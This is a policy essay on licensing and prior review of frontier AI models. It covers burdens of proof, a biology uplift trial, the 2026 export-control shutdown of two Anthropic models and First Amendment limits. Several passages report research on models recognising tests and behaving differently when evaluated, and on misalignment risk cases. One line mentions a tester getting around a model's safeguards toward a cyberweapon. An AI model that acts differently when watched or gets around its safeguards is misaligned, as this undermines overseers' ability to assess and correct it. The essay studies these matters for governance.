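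The reactor cases do show that a review can be short if much of the work happens before it starts. annawang's proposal relies on this idea and would cover internal use as well as public release. A developer would save copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training and send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each one's weights. The waiting period would start with that filing. Training could continue in the meantime, since a rule that halted it would encourage the developer to offer fewer copies for testing. The fingerprint would prove that the checkpoint in use was the one that had completed the waiting period. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

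A family of models would fall under the rule only once one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. If one in four of Google's autumn releases met that threshold, a 90-day review would have fewer than two Google models under review at a time instead of seven. The developer would make the first judgment about which models qualified and would face a penalty if it was wrong, so the size of the queue would depend on how well anyone can measure capability before the long tests begin.

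## Whether a reviewer could tell that a model is safe enough

Extra time and staff help reviewers only if their tests can show whether a model meets the legal standard. Critics of licensing say that no test can, because nobody knows how to show that a frontier model is safe. How much this objection matters depends on the standard, which varies between proposals.

### What a law can ask

A law can require the developer to show that its model is safe, as drug companies and reactor builders already must for their products. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that AI companies might eventually submit a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) makes a similar proposal, modeled on the agencies that approve aircraft, drugs and reactors. Among the proposals,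 the Center for AI Policy's model bill comes closest to this approach.

A law can instead require the government to show that the model is dangerous, as S.5616 does and as the FRONTIER Act does for emergency orders. Or it can require that the model's benefits outweigh its risks, the standard the FRONTIER Act sets for private assessors. S.2938 and the fixed access periods produce information without requiring officials to make a decision.

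If a model is plainly harmless or plainly dangerous, it rarely matters whether a reviewer asks if the model has been shown to be dangerous or if danger has been ruled out. The choice matters a great deal when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is in tests related to biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had. The company had not established that the model was dangerous, but it could no longer clearly rule that out.

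### One ambiguous result, three decisions

The largest public trial on this subject, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), produced such a result. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much the models could help rather than how much the public versions would.

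Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks and got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a substantial hindrance) to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

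If a reviewer had this estimate for a new model, and the law treated a model as too dangerous when it at least doubled a novice's chance of success, there would be about a 14% chance that the model crossed the limit. This assumes that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published interval well.

| What the law asks | What the result supports | Decision |
|---|---|---|
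| Has the developer shown that the model is safe? | A 14% chance of crossing the limit remains | No release |
| Has the government shown that the model is dangerous? | The model probably stays under the limit | Release |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Depends on how often people attempt attacks | Either |

Weighing a model's benefits against its risks requires an estimate of how likely a novice is to cause an outbreak without AI, which the trial did not measure. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year and an outbreak would cost $1 trillion. The expected damage is then $1 billion a year. If the 1.42-fold increase found in the laboratory applies equally to real attacks, the model adds $420 million a year, and a model that brings $5 billion a year in benefits passes easily. If the chance without AI is 2%, the model adds $8.4 billion a year and fails. Experts could reasonably believe either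 percentage.

The standard of proof matters as well as who has the burden. If a law prohibited any increase in a novice's chances and the government had to show only that an increase was more likely than not, it would win on the same data, because the probability of an increase was 85.5%. The FRONTIER Act requires "adequate evidence" at a hearing on an emergency order, which may be a lower standard still. A bill that lets the agency set both the permitted increase in risk and the standard of proof therefore leaves most of the decision to the agency.

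### The objection that no test can support a verdict

The objection to a verdict of any kind has four premises. The evidence for them varies in strength.

**Tests can miss capabilities.** A model that fails a dangerous task in testing might succeed with different prompts or tools. In the biology trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyze, and more practiced users might have gotten more help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

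A test can also become too easy to be informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's post about the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best tests of whether models can do AI research have saturated, so models now score near the top. Such a test cannot distinguish a model whose ability is slightly beyond what it measures from one whose ability is far beyond it. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the international report's experts on an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world.

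**Models may behave differently when tested.** Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) collects figures on it from developers' reports. In a Claude model, researchers found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark and 16% of those in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. The gap suggests that the model was responding to something specific about the tests.

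A model's recognition of a test spoils the result only if the model then acts differently, and findings on whether it does conflict. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that one Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Overall, however, the study found that recognizing a test had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode the model reasoned that the right answer in a test might be to refuse a dangerous pour, but it poured anyway. The 15-point difference might also arise because the most obviously dangerous tasks look most like tests, and a model would refuse those more often anyway.

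Experiments that change awareness directly are more informative than such comparisons. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested. The model then misbehaved more in some staged situations designed to tempt it. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another experiment in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

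That last result complicates a reviewer's job. An official could add a margin if every model behaved somewhat better in tests, but *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark whose authors include British government researchers, points out that a model might also behave worse because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Even experienced evaluators with the same results can disagree about the cause. Anthropic's newer models behaved better in tests than Claude Mythos 5, and the company and the UK's AI Security Institute differed over whether better training or test awareness explained the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

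Testers who have a model's weights, and only those testers, can partly correct for its behaving differently when tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. S.5061 would give the National Security Agency the weights, but S.5616 doesn't clearly entitle its reviewers to anything beyond documents.

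**A high capability score does not establish how likely a model is to cause harm.** The biology trial is good evidence of this because the models had outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge. A panel of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They misjudged both the difficulty of the work and the size of the advantage from AI. Written benchmarks use experts' questions, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

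So a score on a knowledge test overstated the danger in this case. It could understate the danger in others, such as when someone builds a tool that guides a novice step by step through work that the model alone explains badly. A reviewer who refused releases based on benchmark scores would block some safe models and approve some dangerous ones, without knowing how often each happened.

**Safeguards change after release.** An approval covers a model and its filters, usage rules and monitoring, all of which the developer can change the next day. Safeguards can also fail by accident. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed a gap in its classifiers that the company had not noticed for eleven months. The company then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer who had examined the classifiers before release would have had no reason to look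 again.

A review of a model with published weights should assume no safeguards at all, which is how the biology trial tested its models.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nonprofit evaluator METR has come closer than anyone to doing the job a government reviewer would have, because Anthropic let it examine the company's written arguments that its models were safe. In reviews published in May, October and November 2026, METR agreed each time that the risk was low. It also found serious weaknesses in the evidence.

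The October review covered misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case through a chain of claims, including that the company's models probably lack strong hidden capabilities and are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that the company has not noticed. The report also lists ways the case could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

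In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

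A licensing official with the same material would have had to refuse the license if the law required the developer to prove its model safe, but allow the release if the law required the government to prove danger, since even the critics thought the risk was low. The risk was low because the model wasn't capable enough to do great harm. That argument has to be made again for each more capable model, and at some point it will no longer be true.

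METR called its review relatively lightweight, and its staff worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. A government reviewer with full access might therefore reach a firmer verdict.

METR's later work gives some reason to doubt that. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how far its models were speeding up its own research. METR reported that much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it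 plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In March, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. METR's main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the company's alignment tests. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents. A reviewer deciding before release would not have that evidence unless the law allowed a limited release first.

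### How far the replies succeed

Supporters of review answer that regulators routinely decide under uncertainty. The FDA approves drugs knowing that some will later need new warnings, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors without first observing a meltdown. This is a good answer to the claim that a verdict is impossible, because a rule on the burden of proof always yields one, however poor the evidence.

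Reviewers may often misjudge whether a model is safe enough, because AI risks are harder to measure than those of a drug or a nuclear plant. A drug trial measures roughly what the regulator cares about, which is whether patients recover or get sick. Nuclear engineers have studied how pumps and valves fail for decades, and can combine those failure rates into an estimate for a whole plant. AI evaluators cannot run a trial in which people try to start an epidemic, and they have no comparable failure rates for a model that deceives its developer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. She doubts the value of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims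 until companies make claims precise enough to check. She recommends publishing the evidence so that outsiders can work out what a standard should contain.

The other replies accept much of the objection and narrow the reviewer's job. One is that the reviewer should judge the developer's process as well as the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that regulators in other fields have to be assured that a risk assessment was thorough. METR's May review shows that outsiders can do this. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used Claude, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence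 in Anthropic's report alone.

A court could check those findings and a developer could fix the problems, and Anthropic planned changes to the report in response. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the model's public record supported that conclusion. If the law had made a poor survey a ground for refusal, an official would have blocked a model that METR itself considered very low-risk. A process requirement works better as a reason to send an application back than as a reason to refuse it. A careful company and a careless one with good lawyers would also submit similar paperwork, so a reviewer could tell them apart only by looking at the underlying data.

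The other way to narrow the job is to limit the criteria to harms testers can measure. S.5616 did this by covering only CBRN and cyber risks. An official can compare how novices perform with and without a model, and can count the software flaws the model finds. The biology trial produced an estimate with a stated margin of error. Nobody has produced one for loss of control.

But the trial's margin was wide. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks and only 6.6% did, so the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The tasks alone took eight weeks, longer than any of the fixed access periods, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in the sixth week. The findings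 concern models that are now well over a year old. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since cited "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as a reason for his company's biological safeguards, in a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

Agencies could reduce the cost by running large trials between releases, on the best models available at the time, and using the results to calibrate quicker tests. Reviewers would then run only the quicker tests on each new model. This is probably the most practical way to reach a defensible verdict on biological risk. It would help little with loss of control, the risk that the summer's incidents made urgent, because there is no trial to calibrate the tests against.

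None of these replies deals with safeguards that lapse after approval. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws lessons from aviation, proposes that whoever deploys a system should have to show that its approval is still valid. In AI practice, by contrast, a deployment counts as valid until something goes wrong. If a license had required Anthropic to test its classifiers every month and report the results, the eleven-month gap might have lasted a few weeks, provided the tests covered the part that had failed. Such a rule would also make the first decision less important, because an official could approve a model on uncertain evidence and reconsider as more came in.

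### Whether 10^26 operations is the right trigger

Reviewers see only the models that the law covers, so the definition of a covered model limits everything described above. Most of the bills set the threshold at 10^26 training operations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes such thresholds as a proxy and traces this one to President Biden's 2023 executive order. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25.

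The main criticism is that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months. After two years it has halved three times, so a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations with about 1.3 × 10^25, without needing review. Developers can also raise a model's performance by letting it use more compute when it answers, a technique called inference-time scaling, which a training threshold does not count. Some smaller Gemini models already rival larger competitors.

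The threshold may also cover too many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026 and over 200 by 2030, an average increase of about 48 a year. If each review took 90 days, officials would be examining about 12 models at any time, many of them well behind the best available and of little interest to a reviewer.

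The forecast is an estimate. An exact count would be difficult because companies rarely publish training compute, and Epoch AI has had too little information about some models to estimate it directly. A law can solve this by requiring developers to disclose it.

The alternative is to cover models according to what they can do, as President Trump's order and S.5061 do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies to decide when a model needs stronger protection. Such a trigger tracks the danger more closely, but someone has to test a model to learn whether the law requires testing it. Any weakness in the tests then affects which models the law covers as well as whether they are judged safe. METR had doubts about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed a threshold that Anthropic itself had written. Anthropic's August report also changed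 the company's thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may make such changes to its own policy, but they would cause trouble in a statute with criminal penalties.

The European rules combine the two. A model above the EU's threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can present evidence that it does not, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model because of its capabilities. An American version could keep 10^26 as the point at which a developer must report and run a short set of tests, and reserve the full review for models that do well on them. Officials would also need the power to require testing of smaller models, because a company could otherwise stay below the threshold by training more efficiently, and the government would have no reason to test its model.

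## Whether officials should have the power to refuse release

Even with perfect tests, officials could misuse the power to refuse a release. They might punish a company that had quarreled with the president, or protect established companies from a new rival. Opponents of licensing can now cite an actual case from June 2026, when the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw two models without any licensing statute.

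### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cannot reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

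David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a license to export something. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, according to Just Security. This one cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation covers a defined set of countries,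 while the letter covered nearly all foreigners and named no military-intelligence use.

It is also unclear whether using a model remotely counts as exporting it. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States does count as an export. But someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code, and the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Lutnick's defenders can argue that foreign companies could copy the models through distillation. Still, the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members doubted that existing law covered it. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's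 Most Powerful Models*.

Anthropic would have had limited grounds to sue. Export law exempts the department's decisions from the review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company can argue that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution, but not simply that their reasons were poor. Another company, Legion Legaltech, did sue on June 23.

The department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned the next day with new safety classifiers. SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* says Commerce had reviewed the classifiers' thresholds in private talks with no published standard, and quotes Lutnick as saying his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

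### The charge of de facto licensing

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready during the shutdown, but on June 26 released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman said the government had requested the limited launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

In August 2026 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner accepts that none of these events created a licensing regime on its own, but argues that together they amount to one, because the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer.

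The charge is more accurate about practice than about law. The June letter imposed a license requirement, but only on two Anthropic models, and only after their release. No law required OpenAI to wait. Conner infers from the timing that OpenAI complied because of what had happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, but a company might also hold back a model for two weeks to stay on good terms with an important customer.

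For a developer, an informal review system can be worse than a formal one. If the White House had kept GPT-5.6 in limited preview until October, OpenAI would have had no deadline to cite, no written standard to meet and no decision to appeal. Even S.5616, which had the strongest refusal power of any bill to reach the Senate, would have given OpenAI an explanation and an appeal.

The Center does not want to abolish the power. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and suggests that Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models. It wants every restriction, under any legal authority, to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Covering every legal authority matters because officials who find one statute inconvenient can look for another, as they did in June.

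A congressional override would probably do little. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been able to reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, so a president who had restricted a model could veto the bill to release it. An order that expires unless Congress extends it, like the emergency declaration in the Center for AI Policy's model bill, avoids this problem.

### Favoritism

The June episode gives critics good reason to worry about favoritism. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since February and had tried to designate the company a supply-chain risk. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter. But if Sacks's account is right, the administration acted only after Anthropic refused a specific request.

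The Center for American Progress also worries about abuses hidden from the public. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner with early access to new models before an election. They could approve one company's model while holding back a rival's, perhaps because the president's family had invested in the first company. They could also demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of approval.

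Supporters of a statute reply that all this can already happen without one. Rozenshtein concludes that if the federal government is going to block and unblock models, Congress has to set standards and a process. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar argument. He wanted the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, along with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

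This reply is sound but limited, as the FRONTIER Act shows. If the Act had been law in June, Lutnick would have needed a written finding that Fable posed an imminent catastrophic risk. He would have struggled to justify one if the vulnerabilities were as minor as Anthropic said. But a hearing officer he chose would have had 30 days to rule, and the shutdown lasted 18 days, so it could have ended before anyone outside the department had judged it. Lutnick could also have kept using export law by citing espionage, because the Act's exclusivity clause applies only to actions taken against an imminent catastrophe.

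The risk also grows with the number of decisions. Emergency orders would be rare and conspicuous. Under routine review, every large developer would need approval from the same office several times a year, and an official could ask for a favor without ever refusing a model. Few companies would complain about a request that came with a quick approval. Prior review therefore needs stronger protections against abuse than emergency powers do. Publishing decisions would help, and so would choosing reviewers at random, as in the Center for AI Policy's bill.

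### Capture by large companies

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, including to keep competitors out. Critics of Altman's 2023 licensing proposal suspected the same motive. The usual reply is that the bills' thresholds exempt small companies. On the chips in the earlier example, 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training run would cost about $56 million. A developer with that much to spend on training could probably also afford a few million dollars for a review.

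Evaluation requirements could burden companies that adapt someone else's model. Under S.5616, a startup that spent $50,000 fine-tuning a covered model might have to run the same evaluation as Google. An exemption for changes that add little dangerous capability would remove most of this burden.

Capture can also happen after a law passes, when regulators come to depend on the companies they oversee. The testers would need the developers' explanations to understand the models, and many would hope to work for those developers later. A member from an AI company on the board that S.5061 would create could not vote on a decision that directly benefited the company, but could still vote for a test that a rival's model was likely to fail. Broader recusal rules would reduce this risk, but the board would lose some of the few people who know how to test frontier models.

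### Developers who publish their weights

A power to refuse release would burden developers of open models the most. A company that runs its model on its own servers can respond to a refusal by adding filters or limiting access. A company that publishes its weights cannot rely on either, so a reviewer has to judge the model without those safeguards, knowing that nobody can reverse an approval. Cautious officials would refuse such releases more often, and researchers and small firms that run free models on their own machines would lose the most.

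Supporters of review answer that the best argument for checking a model before release is that release cannot be undone. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a free-market critique of the June order, observes that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, because inspectors can track a machine by its serial number. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no chokepoint remains.

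Prior review is most useful where it does the most harm to open developers. To reduce this conflict, drafters could let officials refuse release only for the danger a model adds beyond that of weights anyone can already download. S.5616 does not do this, since its baseline excludes all covered models. Drafters could also let a developer offer its model from its own servers first and publish the weights some months later, when public use had revealed more about it. This would delay every open release.

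### One department or independent judges

S.5616 and the FRONTIER Act both give the final decision to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss at any time. The Commerce Department also promotes sales of American technology abroad and controls chip exports, so it could use a model's approval as leverage in other disputes. Senator Cruz has argued for "independent judges" instead.

A federal judge holds office for life, hears the developer's experts as well as the government's, and gives reasons for the decision. But judges have no testers of their own, so they would have to choose between two sets of experts on evidence that experienced evaluators already interpret differently. The government would also have the burden of proof, so most ambiguous results would end in release. That would suit people who worry more about an overbearing government than about a catastrophe.

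In foreign intelligence emergencies, federal law lets the attorney general start a wiretap at once but requires an application to a special court within seven days. That court's judges routinely handle classified evidence. A similar rule for AI models would have brought the June letter before a judge by June 19, eleven days before the department lifted its controls.

### Prior restraint

Will Duffield objects to the Center for AI Policy's model bill because he considers licensing a prior restraint on speech. The same objection applies to any law that requires approval before release. England's Printing Act of 1662 required printers to submit their works to an official for approval, and the Supreme Court described such licensing in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) as the core abuse that the First Amendment was written to prevent. If releasing a model is speech, an AI licensing law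 looks much like the English system.

Courts do allow some advance review of speech. The Supreme Court set the conditions in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Freedman had shown a film in his Baltimore theater without submitting it to the state censors, and Maryland convicted him even though it conceded that the censors would have approved the film. The Court reversed the conviction because the system lacked three safeguards:

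1. The censor must have the burden of proving that the film is unprotected speech.
2. Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either grant the license or go to court. Any ban before the court rules can only preserve the status quo.
3. The court must reach a prompt final decision.

In the only reported Maryland film censorship case that recorded the timing, the first court ruling took four months and the appeal took six. In *Teitel Film v. Cusack* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down a Chicago film ordinance that gave officials 50 to 57 days before they had to go to court.

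Later cases limited these rules to censorship. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), the Court struck down a city's licensing scheme for sexually oriented businesses because it had no firm time limits, but three justices wrote that the city did not need all the *Freedman* safeguards. *Thomas* upheld Chicago's permits for large park events, under which officials had up to 28 days to decide and rejected applicants had to sue. Because the permits did not depend on what anyone planned to say, they needed only adequate standards and effective court review. *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), another case about adult businesses, held that ordinary court procedures were prompt enough where the licensing criteria were simple and objective.

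The constitutional question for an AI bill is whether reviewing a model is more like censoring a film or issuing a park permit. An official could refuse a model for what it would say, such as how to make a pathogen, or for what it would do, such as break into computers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect an AI licensing law to involve both kinds of decision. They think a ban on help with biological weapons could survive even the strictest judicial review, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful activities. They are less sure that judges would accept the risk of losing control of AI as a reason, because it may seem too abstract.

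The Court also said in *Thomas* that waivers for favored speakers would be unconstitutional, but that judges should deal with that abuse if a pattern of it appears. An outsider can prove a pattern only from a record of decisions, and the administration's unpublished framework does not provide one.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

These safeguards apply only if a release is speech, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether it is. The best-known precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s a federal appeals court held that Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, had a First Amendment right to publish the source code of his encryption program, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion, but other judges adopted much of its reasoning.

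*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) bases its argument on the nature of weights, which are billions of numbers that tell a computer what to do and that even an expert cannot read. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, that handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain it but does not make the lock speech. Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion about weights, though they think the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, however, warned the government in 2024 that courts might find that controls on publishing weights restrict scientific dialogue.

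Even if model weights are not speech, a model's output might be. Rozenshtein accepts that users may have a right to run a model, much as the government could not ban a video game by calling it machine code. He adds that most people use models on a company's servers and do not need the weights. His argument therefore supports controls on the open publication of weights much better than it supports keeping a hosted model off the market.

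The dispute over whether model outputs are protected speech is about whether speech needs a speaker. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticizes a judge who doubted that "words strung together by an LLM" are speech, and argues that the public has a right to receive information whatever its source. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that a model intends nothing, so there is no speech for a user to have a right to receive. Salib (2024) agrees that the outputs are unprotected and warns that protecting them would threaten safety laws. Mark and Scher take a middle position, that text a person produces with a model is that person's speech.

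The middle position seems the most likely to prevail, because judges will be reluctant to let the government freely censor an essay drafted with a chatbot. Under that position, not every release rule is a prior restraint. The Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), so singling out the tools of speech can violate the Constitution. But a rule aimed at dangerous abilities has a purpose unrelated to anyone's opinions, and a court would probably judge its biological and cyber provisions leniently if officials kept to them.

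### How the bills compare with the safeguards

A careful drafter would still assume that *Freedman* might apply. The table compares three bills with its requirements.

| Safeguard | S.5616 | S.2938 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden on the government | Official must find danger, but the developer has to sue | No refusal to justify | Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at a hearing, but the developer has to sue |
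| Short fixed period before court | Up to 95 days, then a ban with no end date | None, if testing must finish first | Up to 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days |
| Prompt court decision | Ordinary rules only | No provision | Schedule within 10 days of a suit, but only after a final order |

S.5616 would fail the full test. Its review period is longer than the one the Court rejected in *Teitel*, and the prohibition would last until the developer won an appeal or a lawsuit, or the department reversed its decision. The bill might pass the lighter test in *Thomas* if the unpublished rubrics were specific enough to guide officials, though judging whether risk is "insufficiently mitigated" is harder than judging whether someone has paid for a park permit.

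The result for S.2938 depends on whether testing must finish before release, which the bill leaves unclear. If a developer only has to take part in the program, the bill resembles a duty to register, and no official can refuse release. If testing must finish first, a developer might wait indefinitely, which is close to the defect in the Dallas ordinance. Judges prefer interpretations that avoid serious constitutional problems, so the First Amendment gives developers another argument for the milder reading.

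The FRONTIER Act is on safer legal ground than S.5616 because it lets developers release models without asking permission. Congress would also receive a copy of each order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But an order withdrawing a model from sale changes the status quo, and the restriction would begin weeks before a judge could consider most objections. Anthropic's leaked draft, which critics attacked as weak on safety, comes closest to meeting the *Freedman* standard because the government would have to persuade a judge first. Adding a seven-day deadline for going to court would bring the FRONTIER Act much closer to that standard while still letting officials act quickly.

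### Disclosure, liability and self-regulation

Many critics of licensing want some regulation but oppose giving officials a veto. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who praised OpenAI's plan, takes this position in a model statute. His *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* declares that tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, suits fast-changing technology better than licensing does.

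The bill's main duty falls on companies that have spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over three years. They would have to publish a safety and security framework covering the dangers they test for, the safeguards they will add, and the criteria for halting training or release. Developers with 25 million monthly users whose products minors might use, and those that make language models for children, would have to publish a specification of how their models should behave. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both duties.

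A company would therefore set its own conditions for stopping a release. The draft does not expressly require it to follow them, although the Commission could treat a broken public promise as deception under existing law. A company that reached the spending threshold after enactment would have 120 days from its audited accounts to publish its framework, and could release several models in that time. In return, the draft would block new state rules on developers for three years in four areas, including disclosure, which covers safety assessments.

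Ball's draft is more considerate of open models than the licensing bills are. Under it, a court hearing a lawsuit over harm should consider how the developer distributed the model and whether anyone had "material control" over it at the time, meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct it. A company that had published its weights would usually lack that control. The draft creates no presumption either way, so the company could still lose.

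Liability does not require officials to review models before release, but it is least effective at deterring the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can earn $5 billion from a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release is a bad deal for the public. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected liability is only $1 billion, and releasing the model is profitable. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap between expected damage and expected liability if any insurer would sell it. For smaller harms, such as a model that defrauds customers, the threat of lawsuits should work about as well as it does in other industries.

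The companies have preferred to regulate themselves. The leading developers signed safety commitments at the White House in September 2026, but these are, in Trump's phrase, only "morally binding". A moral obligation gives nobody the right to sue, and a company that broke its commitments would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the administration. The commitments therefore leave the president with the same informal influence that worries the Center for American Progress.

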